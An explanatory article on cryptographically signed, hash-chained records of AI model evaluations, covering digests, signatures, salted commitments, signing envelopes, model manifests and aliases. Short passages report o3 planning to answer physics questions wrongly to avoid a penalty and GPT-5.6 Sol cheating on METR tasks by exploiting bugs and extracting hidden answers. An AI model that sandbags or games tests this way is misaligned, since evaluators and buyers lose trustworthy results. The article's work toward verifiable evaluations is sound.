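# Signed, Hash-Chained Records of AI Model Evaluations

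## Evaluation results, hashes and signatures

A signed, hash-chained evaluation history is a series of test results for an AI model. Each entry carries the signature of whoever vouches for it and a short fingerprint of the previous entry, so later edits to an old entry create a mismatch. Such a history is meant to help people check past results. For example, a developer might announce in March that version 3 of its model passed a safety test, with harmful answers to 2% of the prompts. In December, someone outside the company, such as a hospital about to buy the product, may want to know who ran the test, on which model, and whether the figure now on the developer's website matches the one from March.

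### How developers publish results now

An evaluation measures what a model does on a fixed set of tasks. For a chatbot, this can be a list of questions and an answer key. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, needs a more elaborate set-up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, name its parts: the benchmark (the tasks and their solutions), the language model, the scaffold (the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model) and the harness, which hosts the agent, tracks its calls and handles the grading. The score depends on all of them. In their examples, giving an agent tools it lacked frequently improves performance by over 10% without changing the model. "Version 3 passed" is therefore shorthand for a claim about the whole set-up, and the hospital would need the other parts as well as the model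 to repeat the test.

With a major release, a developer usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes the model's tests and the developer's interpretation of the results. Other results appear on product pages or on leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score. The developer hosts the system card and product page itself and can replace either one. An outsider may have no way to notice the change unless somebody kept a copy.

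Leaderboards have more structure, though they can require little information for an entry. On the Hugging Face Hub, a site where developers share models and datasets, scores are stored in small text files inside each model's repository. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* explains that anyone can add results to any model by submitting such a file. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an entry needs only a benchmark, a task and a number; notes on the set-up are optional. The site gives a "verified" badge to results from runs on its own computing service. EvalEval, which also displays evaluation results, gives a "verified" checkmark to numbers submitted through the organisation's own account. "Verified" can therefore refer to how someone ran a test or to who submitted the number, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the second for the first.

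*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for agent evaluations, states that its current release still produces unsigned reports that "any party in the chain could edit". When a developer tests its own model and nobody checks the result, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates that result as providing "very little confidence on its own".

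### Hash functions and digests

A cryptographic hash function h: {0,1}* → {0,1}^l takes data of any length, from a one-line score to a large file of model weights, and returns a digest of l bits. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. Two people who hash the same file get the same digest. Changing a single figure in the file, such as 2% to 3%, produces a digest that looks unrelated to the old one. Someone who recorded the original digest can therefore hash the file again later and compare the two digests to check whether the file has changed.

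There are infinitely many possible files and only 2^256 digests, so different files with the same digest must exist. The scheme's security depends on nobody being able to find them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the requirements in *Hash Functions*, and two of them matter most here. Collision resistance means that it is computationally infeasible to find any two different inputs with the same digest. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one input, it is computationally infeasible to find a different input with the same digest.

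The properties of a hash function guard against different kinds of cheating. *Computer Security*, a university lecture by Jacobs and Daemen (2017), illustrates second-preimage resistance with a contract for 300,000 euros. Alice and Bob leave only its printed hash with a notary. If Bob can then write a contract for 500,000 euros with the same hash, the notary's copy will match both the false contract and the real one. This is difficult because Bob must match the hash of a document that already exists.

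Cheating is easier for a developer that writes both documents. It could draft two versions of its March report, one with a 2% failure rate and one with 9%, and vary trivial details in each until the two have the same digest. It could then publish that digest in March and decide in December which version to show. With n drafts there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^256, so a match becomes likely at around n = 2^128. NIST therefore rates the strength of SHA-256 at 128 bits against collisions, half the length of its output, and at up to 256 bits against second preimages. Even 2^128 attempts are computationally infeasible.

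These strengths can fall as attacks improve. NIST deprecated an older function, SHA-1, in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, citing a published attack and the potential for brute-force attacks.

NIST also asks for preimage resistance, which means that nobody should be able to recover an input from its digest. This lets a developer publish the digest of a confidential report and reveal the report later. Preimage resistance does not protect a message that outsiders can guess, since anyone can hash the words "pass" and "fail" and compare the results with the published digest.

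### Keys, signatures and forgery

Anyone can compute a digest, so the hospital cannot tell from a digest alone who vouches for the report. Digital signatures, an idea that goes back to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in 1976, let it check this. Each signer has a key pair, made up of a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a mathematically related public key, which anyone may have. In the usual procedure, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes, the signer hashes the message and runs a signing algorithm on the digest and the private key to produce the signature. The recipient hashes the message again and runs a verification algorithm on the new digest, the signature and the public key. Verification fails if even one character of the message has changed since it was signed. An evaluation record is a structured statement that a given model, tested in a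 given way, produced a given result, and it becomes an attestation when an identified party signs it.

Forging a signature means producing a new one that verifies, without having the private key. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) ranks the ways an attacker might succeed. In a total break, the attacker computes the secret key. In universal forgery, the attacker finds another method that signs as well as the key does. Selective forgery produces a signature on one message the attacker chose beforehand, and existential forgery produces one on at least one message, which may be gibberish. The paper presents a scheme that resists even existential forgery by an attacker who can first ask the real signer to sign other messages, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. Its example of such a signer is a notary, who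 must sign more or less whatever people bring, and an evaluation company that signs reports for paying clients is in a similar position.

Cryptographers still work to this standard. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, uses it to analyse a scheme in which the signer hashes k separate fields describing an event and signs the resulting list of digests. Kao proves that an attacker's chance of passing off an event that the signer never processed is at most

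k × (chance of finding a hash collision) + (chance of forging a signature).

If both chances are negligible, so is their sum. The proof assumes that the private key stays secret, and anyone who steals it can produce valid signatures.

A developer can deceive the hospital without breaking any cryptography, by showing it a genuine signed report on version 2 and letting it assume that the report is about version 3. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, passing around somebody's authentic signature does not count as forging it.

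A valid signature also does not identify anyone until the verifier knows whose public key it is using. NIST observes that anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The hospital therefore has to get the evaluator's public key from somewhere other than the report it is checking. One common source is a certificate, in which an authority the hospital already trusts signs a statement linking the key to a name.

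### Who is involved, and what each might hide

The developer trains the model and usually announces its evaluation results. It has good reasons to keep the weights and much of the system's design confidential, but it may also want to hide a failed test or the failed attempts before a pass.

The evaluator, which runs the test, may be a team inside the developer, a contractor or a government institute. It often wants to keep the test questions secret, because they are no longer useful for measurement once they leak into training data. It might also prefer not to mention a bug in its grading software, or how much of its income comes from the developer.

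A log operator stores the records and shows them to others. It might lose an entry and hide the loss, or backdate an entry to help a client. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes this collusion between a record-keeping service and its client as the fundamental problem of time-stamping.

The verifier is the person or program that runs the cryptographic checks. It has the least opportunity to mislead, because anyone with the same files and keys can repeat the checks. The auditor interprets the verified history and reports on it. This takes judgement, and an auditor paid by the developer may be reluctant to draw attention to a gap. One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the developer is also the evaluator and the log operator, the hospital is relying on one company's honesty, even if the records carry many signatures.

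Haber and Stornetta imagined a company that handles many documents each day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. They called such documents "tamper-unpredictable", because nobody knows in advance which ones will need doctoring. If the company routinely timestamps all of them, it is too late to doctor any by the time someone finds out. Some evaluation results are also tamper-unpredictable. For example, a middling score on a persuasion test may not trouble anyone until a scandal months later. A failed safety test is different, because the developer knows that day that the result is unwelcome, and the easiest remedy is never to record it.

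### Four separate questions

People who ask whether a result is "verified" may be asking who said it, whether anyone has altered it, whether anything is missing, or whether it is true. The tools above mainly help answer the first two questions. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists only two assurances that a signature provides: that the claimed signatory signed the information, and that nobody modified it afterwards.

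The second assurance does not cover changes by the signer, because a signature only exposes changes made by someone without the private key. If the evaluator later wants to replace the 2% figure, it can write a new report, date it March and sign it, and the new report will verify just as the old one did. Detecting this requires something outside the signer's control, which is why records are linked into a hash chain and digests are lodged with outside parties.

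Neither a hash chain nor a signature can show that the history is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of what agents do, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects only the events that reach it, and some may not. One authentic record of a failure is enough to refute a developer's claim that its model never failed the test, but no number of authentic passes can prove that claim, because a failure may have gone unrecorded.

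A valid signature does not show that the signed result is correct. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of agent tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also quote reasoning from another test, in which OpenAI's o3 planned to answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a possible penalty for doing too well. An evaluator could have signed either result in good faith.

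The hospital's question about which model the evaluator tested applies to all four. A signed report can name version 3, but tying that name to particular weights, and those weights to the service customers use, requires additional mechanisms. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that the key management for one leading approach "does not currently exist for AI systems".

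### Where the idea came from

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta were at Bellcore, a telecommunications research company, when they began working on how to date digital documents. They started from the example of the laboratory notebook, which has dated entries, numbered pages sewn into the binding and perhaps a notary's stamp at intervals. Tampering with paper tends to leave marks, but a digital file can look the same after an edit.

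Haber and Stornetta first considered a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. The service would need a lot of storage and could read every document. Sending it only a digest of the document solves both problems. If the service signs the digest together with the date, the client can immediately check that the service made no mistake, but a dishonest service could still sign a false date. To address this, Haber and Stornetta proposed in 1991 to link each timestamp to the ones before it, so that inserting a backdated document would contradict certificates already held by other clients.

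In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) combined many timestamps into a single value and suggested printing it in a newspaper every day, so that copies would survive on library microfilm. The company Surety opened a commercial service for linked timestamps in January 1995. Later designers used the same techniques to build other tamper-evident logs, including the transparency log, an append-only public list that lets outsiders detect when an operator removes or changes an entry.

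The AI versions are recent. Kao's scheme is for regulated work such as clinical trials. *Agent Flight Recorder* mentions a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that describes a hash-chained format for agent audit records. For evaluation reports, *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* still lists the basic steps as planned work: hashing the test's specification and the identifiers of the agent and model, and signing the resulting report.

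## What a signed evaluation record contains

A signature protects only what the signer wrote down. If the developer's March report gives a failure rate but leaves out the instructions the model received, cryptography cannot settle an argument about those instructions in December. The record therefore needs to include the details that people are likely to dispute later.

The invented record below describes the developer's March test in JSON, a common text format that stores data as named fields. It shows only the first four of the 64 characters in each SHA-256 digest.

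```
{
  "model":       {"name": "Version 3", "digest": "sha256:91be..."},
  "test":        {"name": "Harmful Requests", "version": "1.4",
                  "items": "sha256:c07d..."},
  "test_code":   "sha256:5a12...",
  "settings":    {"system_prompt": "sha256:e8f3...",
                  "temperature": "0.7", "attempts_per_prompt": 1,
                  "safety_filter": "on"},
  "scoring":     "Harmful if 2 of 3 graders agree; refusals count
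                  as harmless; crashed runs count as harmful",
  "result":      {"harmful": 20, "prompts": 1000,
                  "interval_95": ["0.013", "0.031"]},
  "transcripts": {"digest": "sha256:3d6a...",
                  "location": "evaluator archive, run 0412"},
  "evaluator":   "Example Evaluations Ltd",
  "time":        "2026-03-12T14:05:00Z",
  "sequence":    41
}
```

### What each field settles

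The record includes the model's name for human readers and a digest that identifies one exact set of files. The name alone is not enough because a developer may use it for several versions. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one, and a careless report could list results from either under the same name. An evaluator that can reach the model only over the internet cannot compute the digest and has to get it from the developer.

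The test's name, version and item digest help readers judge whether two scores are comparable. The name alone is not always enough, because two models can score the same in one format of a test and differently in another. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes such a case. OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test in a format with one right answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which makes the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

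The digest of the test code covers the software that runs the test and grades the answers. If someone repeats the test in December and gets 4%, the digest shows whether they used the same program. If someone later finds a bug, like the HCAST scoring error described earlier, anyone can use the digest to list the results that came from the faulty version.

The settings include the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each question), the temperature (how much randomness goes into its answers) and the number of attempts. These can change the result a lot. For example, if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, ten attempts would produce at least one for about 18% of prompts. The safety filter also matters to the hospital, which may plan to use the model without one.

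The result gives counts as well as a range, because 2% can mean 20 harmful answers in 1,000 or one in 50. With 1,000 prompts, a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson method) runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. With 50 prompts, it runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, and the hospital might reasonably refuse to buy on that evidence. Neither interval accounts for grading errors.

The transcripts are the full text of the model's inputs and outputs. They are too bulky for the record and may be confidential, so the record holds their digest instead. An auditor who doubts the grading can ask for the transcripts, check them against the digest and grade them again. The auditor also needs to know where the transcripts are stored. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record of work by AI agents that cites each session log by both its digest and its location.

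The evaluator's name identifies who is responsible for the result, and a careful record would also include the terms under which the evaluator worked. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

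The last two fields, the time and the sequence number, are weaker evidence than they look. The evaluator fills in the time and could write any date. Someone who holds records 40 and 42 would know to ask for 41, but the sequence number doesn't reveal a run that nobody numbered.

### Why the scoring rule belongs inside the record

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half of the time. During the test, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the result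 in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure.

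All three figures come from the same runs of the same model. An evaluator could sign a record that gives only "71 hours", and every digest in it would match, but a reader could not tell from it that the usual rule gives a figure about a sixth as large. The record should also explain how the evaluator identified cheating, since METR stresses that the measurement depends on how cheating is detected as well as how it is treated.

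The rule has to be part of what the evaluator signs. If the record only links to a web page, somebody can edit the page later. A long rule can go in a separate document if the record contains that document's digest. The evaluator can still choose the rule after seeing the results, unless it has committed to the rule beforehand, which researchers call pre-registration.

### What published reports leave out

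Many published reports don't give enough detail to fill in these fields. STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. Its items include the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty and the number of runs.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose partly for their detail. At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but the account of any single test usually met far fewer. The o3 report's account of one biology test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. For the virology test, the Gemini report gave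 confidence intervals but omitted the scores of human experts, while the other two reports gave the experts' scores but omitted confidence intervals.

No report included an example question or specified which results would have changed its conclusions. None fully described the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and sampling the evaluator used to draw out the model's abilities. Most of these details belong under "settings" in the invented record.

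Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. They suggest that developers might withhold elicitation details because the details could help attackers or be commercially valuable. They propose that developers show the full details to an independent third party, which then confirms publicly that the work followed good practice. A signed record makes this review easier to check. The evaluator puts the digest of the full settings file in the record, and the third party confirms that it reviewed the file with that digest.

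### Committing to confidential test items

An evaluator may want to keep its questions secret and still be able to prove later that it did not swap them. Plain digests do not hide short entries such as "pass", "fail" or a multiple-choice answer, because outsiders can hash every possible entry and compare the results. If the evaluator published a plain digest of each correct answer in a test with options A to E, anyone could recover the entire answer key by hashing five letters.

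A salted commitment prevents this. For each item m, the evaluator draws a random string s, called the salt, and publishes

c = h(s ‖ m),

where ‖ means that one string follows directly after the other. To open the commitment later, the evaluator reveals s and m, and the verifier computes the digest again. If the salt has 256 random bits, an outsider who correctly guesses that the answer is "B" has no practical way to confirm it, because there are 2^256 possible salts to try. The evaluator, for its part, cannot open c as a different item without finding a hash collision.

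The salts need a fixed length. Otherwise the evaluator could commit to "x10" and later claim that the salt was "x" and the item "10", or that the salt was "x1" and the item "0". Each item also needs its own salt. If all the items share one, opening a single item reveals the salt, and anyone can then guess the others as before.

In the invented record, "items" could be the digest of a list of 1,000 such commitments. The evaluator could then give an auditor the list and the salts for 20 items, and keep the other 980 secret. The evaluator must store the salts safely, since nobody can open a commitment without its salt. An evaluator that wants to avoid scrutiny could claim to have lost the salts, so an auditor may want a third party to hold a copy.

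### Turning the record into bytes

Hash functions and signature algorithms work on bytes, and the same JSON data can take many forms as bytes. These two files contain the same information:

```
{"harmful":20,"prompts":1000}
{"prompts": 1000, "harmful": 20}
```

The first is 29 bytes long and the second is 32. They have different digests, so a signature made on one fails on the other. Even an invisible change alters the digest. A file that contains only `{}` has a SHA-256 digest that begins 44136fa3, but with a line break at the end the digest begins ca3d163b. If a database or web server reformats a signed record, an honest result can look like a forgery.

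One solution is canonicalisation, converting the data to a single agreed form before hashing it. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) defines such a form for JSON. It sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one way, so both files above become the first one. The signer and the verifier each convert their own copy and should arrive at the same bytes. Because the scheme follows JavaScript's rules for numbers, whole numbers above 2^53 can lose their last digits. Evaluators who record a large random seed so that others can repeat a run should therefore store it as text.

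The other solution is to sign the exact bytes and keep them. The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) does this. As Sigstore's *package dsse* explains, the signature covers the payload together with a label for its type. For the 29-byte file above, the signer would sign this string:

```
DSSEv1 16 application/json 29 {"harmful":20,"prompts":1000}
```

The numbers are the lengths of the type and the payload in bytes, so the boundary between the two is unambiguous. Including the type stops an attacker from passing off the signed bytes as another kind of document. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows the finished package, which holds the payload, its type and one or more signatures, each with the name of a key. The signature does not cover the key's name, so a verifier should treat the name only as a hint about which of its trusted keys to try.

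DSSE lets the verifier check the signature before interpreting the contents and avoids errors in converting them to canonical form, but someone has to preserve the original bytes. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, recommends using both methods when signing a model, by putting the list of file digests into canonical form and then wrapping it in a DSSE envelope.

Neither method removes every ambiguity. A dishonest evaluator could sign a file that lists "harmful" twice, first as 20 and then as 2. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so the auditor and the hospital could verify the same signature and read different results. JCS accepts only a stricter kind of JSON that forbids repeated names, but a verifier that uses DSSE alone has to check for them itself.

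### Wrapping the record as an in-toto statement

A verifier also needs to identify the kind of claim and the model it concerns. The open-source project in-toto publishes a framework for verifiable claims about how people produce software, and describes the framework as still under development. An in-toto statement identifies one or more subjects by digest and includes a predicate containing the claims about them. The predicate type specifies which fields software should expect. For an evaluation record, the subject would be the model and the predicate would contain everything else.

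The existing in-toto predicate for test results suits ordinary software tests but is a poor fit for model evaluations. The code documentation lists six fields: the configuration, an overall result, a web link, and lists of tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. There is no field for a sample size, a confidence interval or a scoring rule. An evaluator could put these in a linked configuration file, but it would be better to define a new predicate type and publish its specification.

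The evaluator encodes the statement as bytes, signs the DSSE string with its private key and puts the payload, its type and the signature in the envelope. The verifier takes the payload from the envelope, rebuilds the string and checks the signature with a public key it already accepts for that evaluator. It should then check that the predicate type is the one it expects and that the subject's digest belongs to the model it is checking. Without the digest check, the developer could still pass off its old report as a report on version 2.

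### What a valid signature proves

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats every signed statement about a model as a claim by somebody. In an integrity claim, identity A attests that model X has a certain digest. In a provenance claim, A attests that a certain process and inputs produced X. In the third kind, a generic property claim, A attests that X has property P, and CoSAI gives a benchmark score as an example.

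Under this approach, the hospital first decides whether it trusts the evaluator, then checks the signature. CoSAI says that the hospital can believe the contents if the signature is valid, and can reduce its trust in the evaluator if the claim later proves false. The signature shows only that the claim came from that evaluator, so the hospital's belief in the claim rests on its earlier decision to trust the evaluator.

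Kainan and Hershman define the cryptographic part more narrowly, as covering who signed the payload and whether it has changed, but not whether it is complete or true. NIST lists the same two assurances. From the invented record, the hospital learns that someone with access to Example Evaluations' private key signed those exact bytes, including the claim of 20 harmful answers in 1,000. The signature doesn't show whether the test took place or whether the date is correct.

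CoSAI also advises signing a model as early as possible, because a malicious insider could change it between the end of training and its release. The same reasoning applies to evaluation results. If the evaluator signs when the run finishes and the developer signs again at publication, comparing the two records will reveal any change made in between. Separate signatures also let each party vouch only for what it knows, so the developer can attest to the model's digest and the evaluator to the score.

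### Existing tools

Some software already signs evaluation results. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* documents a command-line tool in which one command creates DSSE attestations for the files from a finished run. A second command signs the attestations using Sigstore, a service that ties short-lived keys to existing online identities, and a third verifies the signatures. Users can also obtain a receipt from a transparency log.

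The verification command also lets the user restrict which identities to accept. The documentation's example restricts only the issuer, GitHub's service for automated jobs. GitHub issues credentials to jobs in many unrelated projects, so a hospital would also have to name the evaluator's project. Otherwise, it might accept a record signed by a stranger.

The software company Akka offers a tool for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to Akka's *Signed evidence*, every run produces a DSSE envelope around an in-toto statement. The statement records the dataset and its version, the target's build identifier and model name, the attack styles, the version of every grading rule and the digest of the final report. These fields cover much of the invented record, including the scoring rule. The published list does not mention sampling settings, and it identifies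 the model by name rather than by digest.

Akka says a compliance review can read the attestation as proof that the run happened, but a signature alone cannot prove that. The signing key is the same one the customer's build system uses for software releases. The signature therefore identifies the organisation that built the product, so an auditor would be reading a self-assessment.

The large cloud services lag behind these tools. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock as it stood on 22 May 2026. All except Anthropic offered a way to run evaluations and report the results, but OpenAI, Google and AWS did not sign those results. OpenAI's evaluation service was due to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close a month later.

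Ansari rates ordinary evaluation reporting as deployable now, but "cryptographically attestable" results as needing roughly five to ten years of research and development. That estimate seems too pessimistic if it refers to signatures alone, since insidellms and Akka already provide them. It is more plausible for the example Ansari cites, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a particular model produced the reported score without revealing the model. Signing the models themselves is already routine at scale. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, in a format that developers could extend to include a model card, which often contains test scores.

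## Identifying the model that was tested and the model that is served

The invented record identifies the developer's model by a name and a digest, sha256:91be.... The hospital can check that digest if it downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. But many commercial developers offer their models only as an online service, in which case the hospital receives the model's answers without its files and cannot check the digest.

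### Model files and manifests

A large model usually comes as a folder. The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, may fill dozens of files. Smaller files hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. The answers depend on all of them, so the developer identifies the folder with a manifest, a list of every file's path and digest:

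```
config.json                         sha256:7e02...
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors    sha256:0c9f...
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors    sha256:d358...
tokenizer.json                      sha256:b41d...
```

Hashing the manifest gives a single digest for the whole folder, which could be the 91be... in the record.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a format for signing these lists. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, one signature covers the entire manifest. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of version 3 with the tokenizer of version 2. Every signature would verify, even though nobody had tested that combination. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

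Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a program for signing models, lists a model's files as the subjects of an in-toto statement and puts the statement in a signed DSSE envelope. To verify a model, the program checks the signature, hashes the hospital's copy of each file and compares the hashes with those in the signed list.

The program hashes whole files or slices of files, so saving the same weights in a different file format produces a new manifest, even if the model still gives the same answers. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not how much the model's behaviour has changed.

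### Which changes invalidate the old result

If the developer changes how version 3 runs after the March test, the 2% figure may no longer apply. That depends on the change, and the manifest of the weights is not always a reliable way to tell.

Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, to save memory and money. This changes the files, so they no longer match the manifest, but the model's scores may barely change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) compared five models with their 8-bit copies on four benchmarks. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Quantizing the smaller Llama-3-8B lowered its score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%. None of the four benchmarks measures harmful answers, so the evaluator would have to repeat the safety test before applying the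 March result to a quantized copy. Some serving software can also quantize the weights as it loads them, which leaves the files and their manifest unchanged. The record's subject should therefore include the precision at which the model ran.

A new system prompt or safety filter can change a model's answers while the weights stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about changes after release, notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not apply that filter. A rate of harmful answers measured on one service may therefore not hold on the other. A test without any filter still describes the underlying model, which would interest a hospital that plans to add its own filter. For a finished product, the record's subject should cover the system prompt and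 the filter as well as the weights.

The evaluator can put all these digests in a deployment manifest and use the manifest's digest as the record's subject. Listing the weights, prompt and filter as separate subjects would be riskier, because a verifier that matched only the weights might accept the record for a service with a different filter.

Some services use a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models, often to save money on easy questions. Suppose version 3 gives harmful answers to 2% of the test prompts and a smaller model gives them to 9%. If the router sends a random 80% of prompts to version 3, the expected rate for the whole service is

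0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 9% = 3.4%.

Routers don't usually choose at random, though. If this one treats all the test prompts as easy and sends them to the smaller model, the rate is 9%. The evaluator therefore has to test through the router, and the deployment manifest should cover the router's code and rules and every model it can choose. Some routers may also send the same prompt to a different model when traffic is heavy, so the transcripts should record which model produced each answer. An outside evaluator may not be able to learn this, since Abraham and Bucknall found no provider in their sample that disclosed it in its responses.

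Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can weaken a model's refusals, so the March result doesn't carry over to a fine-tuned copy. The copy needs its own manifest, test and record, and the record can include the original's digest to show which model the copy came from. Developers often save the changes as a small adapter file that the serving software combines with the original weights. If the adapter is in another folder, the original files still match their manifest, so the deployment manifest has to list the adapter too.

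### deepseek-chat

Customers' software usually reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), and each request includes the model's name. Some names refer to a fixed version, called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time.

One such alias is `deepseek-chat`, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under this name, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 on 17 May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Some of the changes were large. On 24 March 2025, DeepSeek replaced V3 with V3-0324, and the reported score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39.6% to 59.4%. If a record signed a week earlier had named only `deepseek-chat`, it would soon have seemed to describe a much stronger model. DeepSeek replaced the model again on 22 and 29 September 2025, so a ten-day evaluation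 around then could have mixed answers from three models under one name.

DeepSeek published the name and date of each new version, so these were not silent updates as Abraham and Bucknall define them. A reader who knew when a test took place could look up the version. However, identifying the model would then depend on the time field, one of the weakest in the record.

A better approach is to record the version at the time of the test. In an example from DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing*, the software requests `deepseek-chat` and the response lists the model as `deepseek-v3.1-terminus`. An evaluator should save both names. The web address in that example also contains an expiry date, 15 October 2025, so anyone who wanted to repeat a test there had to do it by then.

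A version number in the name doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. In April 2026, DeepSeek introduced `deepseek-v4-flash` as the name for a preview version. On 31 July, it replaced the preview with a model of the same size that had gone through new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. On 10 September, it began sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which belongs to a new family with a different architecture.

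### The Silent Updates study

Abraham and Bucknall's study, published in August 2026, examined whether outsiders can connect published safety evaluations to the models that customers use. It covered nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts that serve models from several developers, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI. A single rater answered 29 questions about each of the nine companies, using public documents and ordinary API access. The study used a separate set of four questions for the hosts.

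| What the provider publishes | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented name for a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots its aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot customers can call | 1, in part |
| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

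Anthropic had the partial success. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. These scores help readers judge the worst case but don't describe the model customers use.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card doesn't specify which one produced the results. Even if it did, a customer would have to trust OpenAI that this snapshot had answered a given request. No provider passed the last test in the table because, even when a provider returns a precise model name with every response, customers have no public way to check which weights, system prompt and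 filter were used.

Some individual scores are open to question. A co-author checked whether the more than 270 entries of evidence supported them, but did not score the providers independently. The paper also gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The zero in the table is more reliable, because a single counterexample would have disproved it, and Abraham and Bucknall searched for one in current and archived documentation and in the appendices of system cards. The result covers only public evidence, and a provider may keep much better records internally.

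Abraham and Bucknall consider terms such as "substantial modification" in current AI rules too vague to determine when a provider must act, so they propose three triggers. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, filter or router, would require a logged disclosure. A measurable drift in the model's answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A large enough change in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. These triggers would catch all the changes discussed above except perhaps a mild quantization. The numerical thresholds are still only illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers might tune their models to the chosen prompts while their other behaviour drifts.

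### Replicate's content hashes

Abraham and Bucknall argue that the missing link between the evaluated model and the served model is already technically possible. Their strongest example is Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a content hash, and keeps old versions available. They go too far in claiming that an evaluator who records this hash can later verify that the served model is "bit-identical to the evaluated one".

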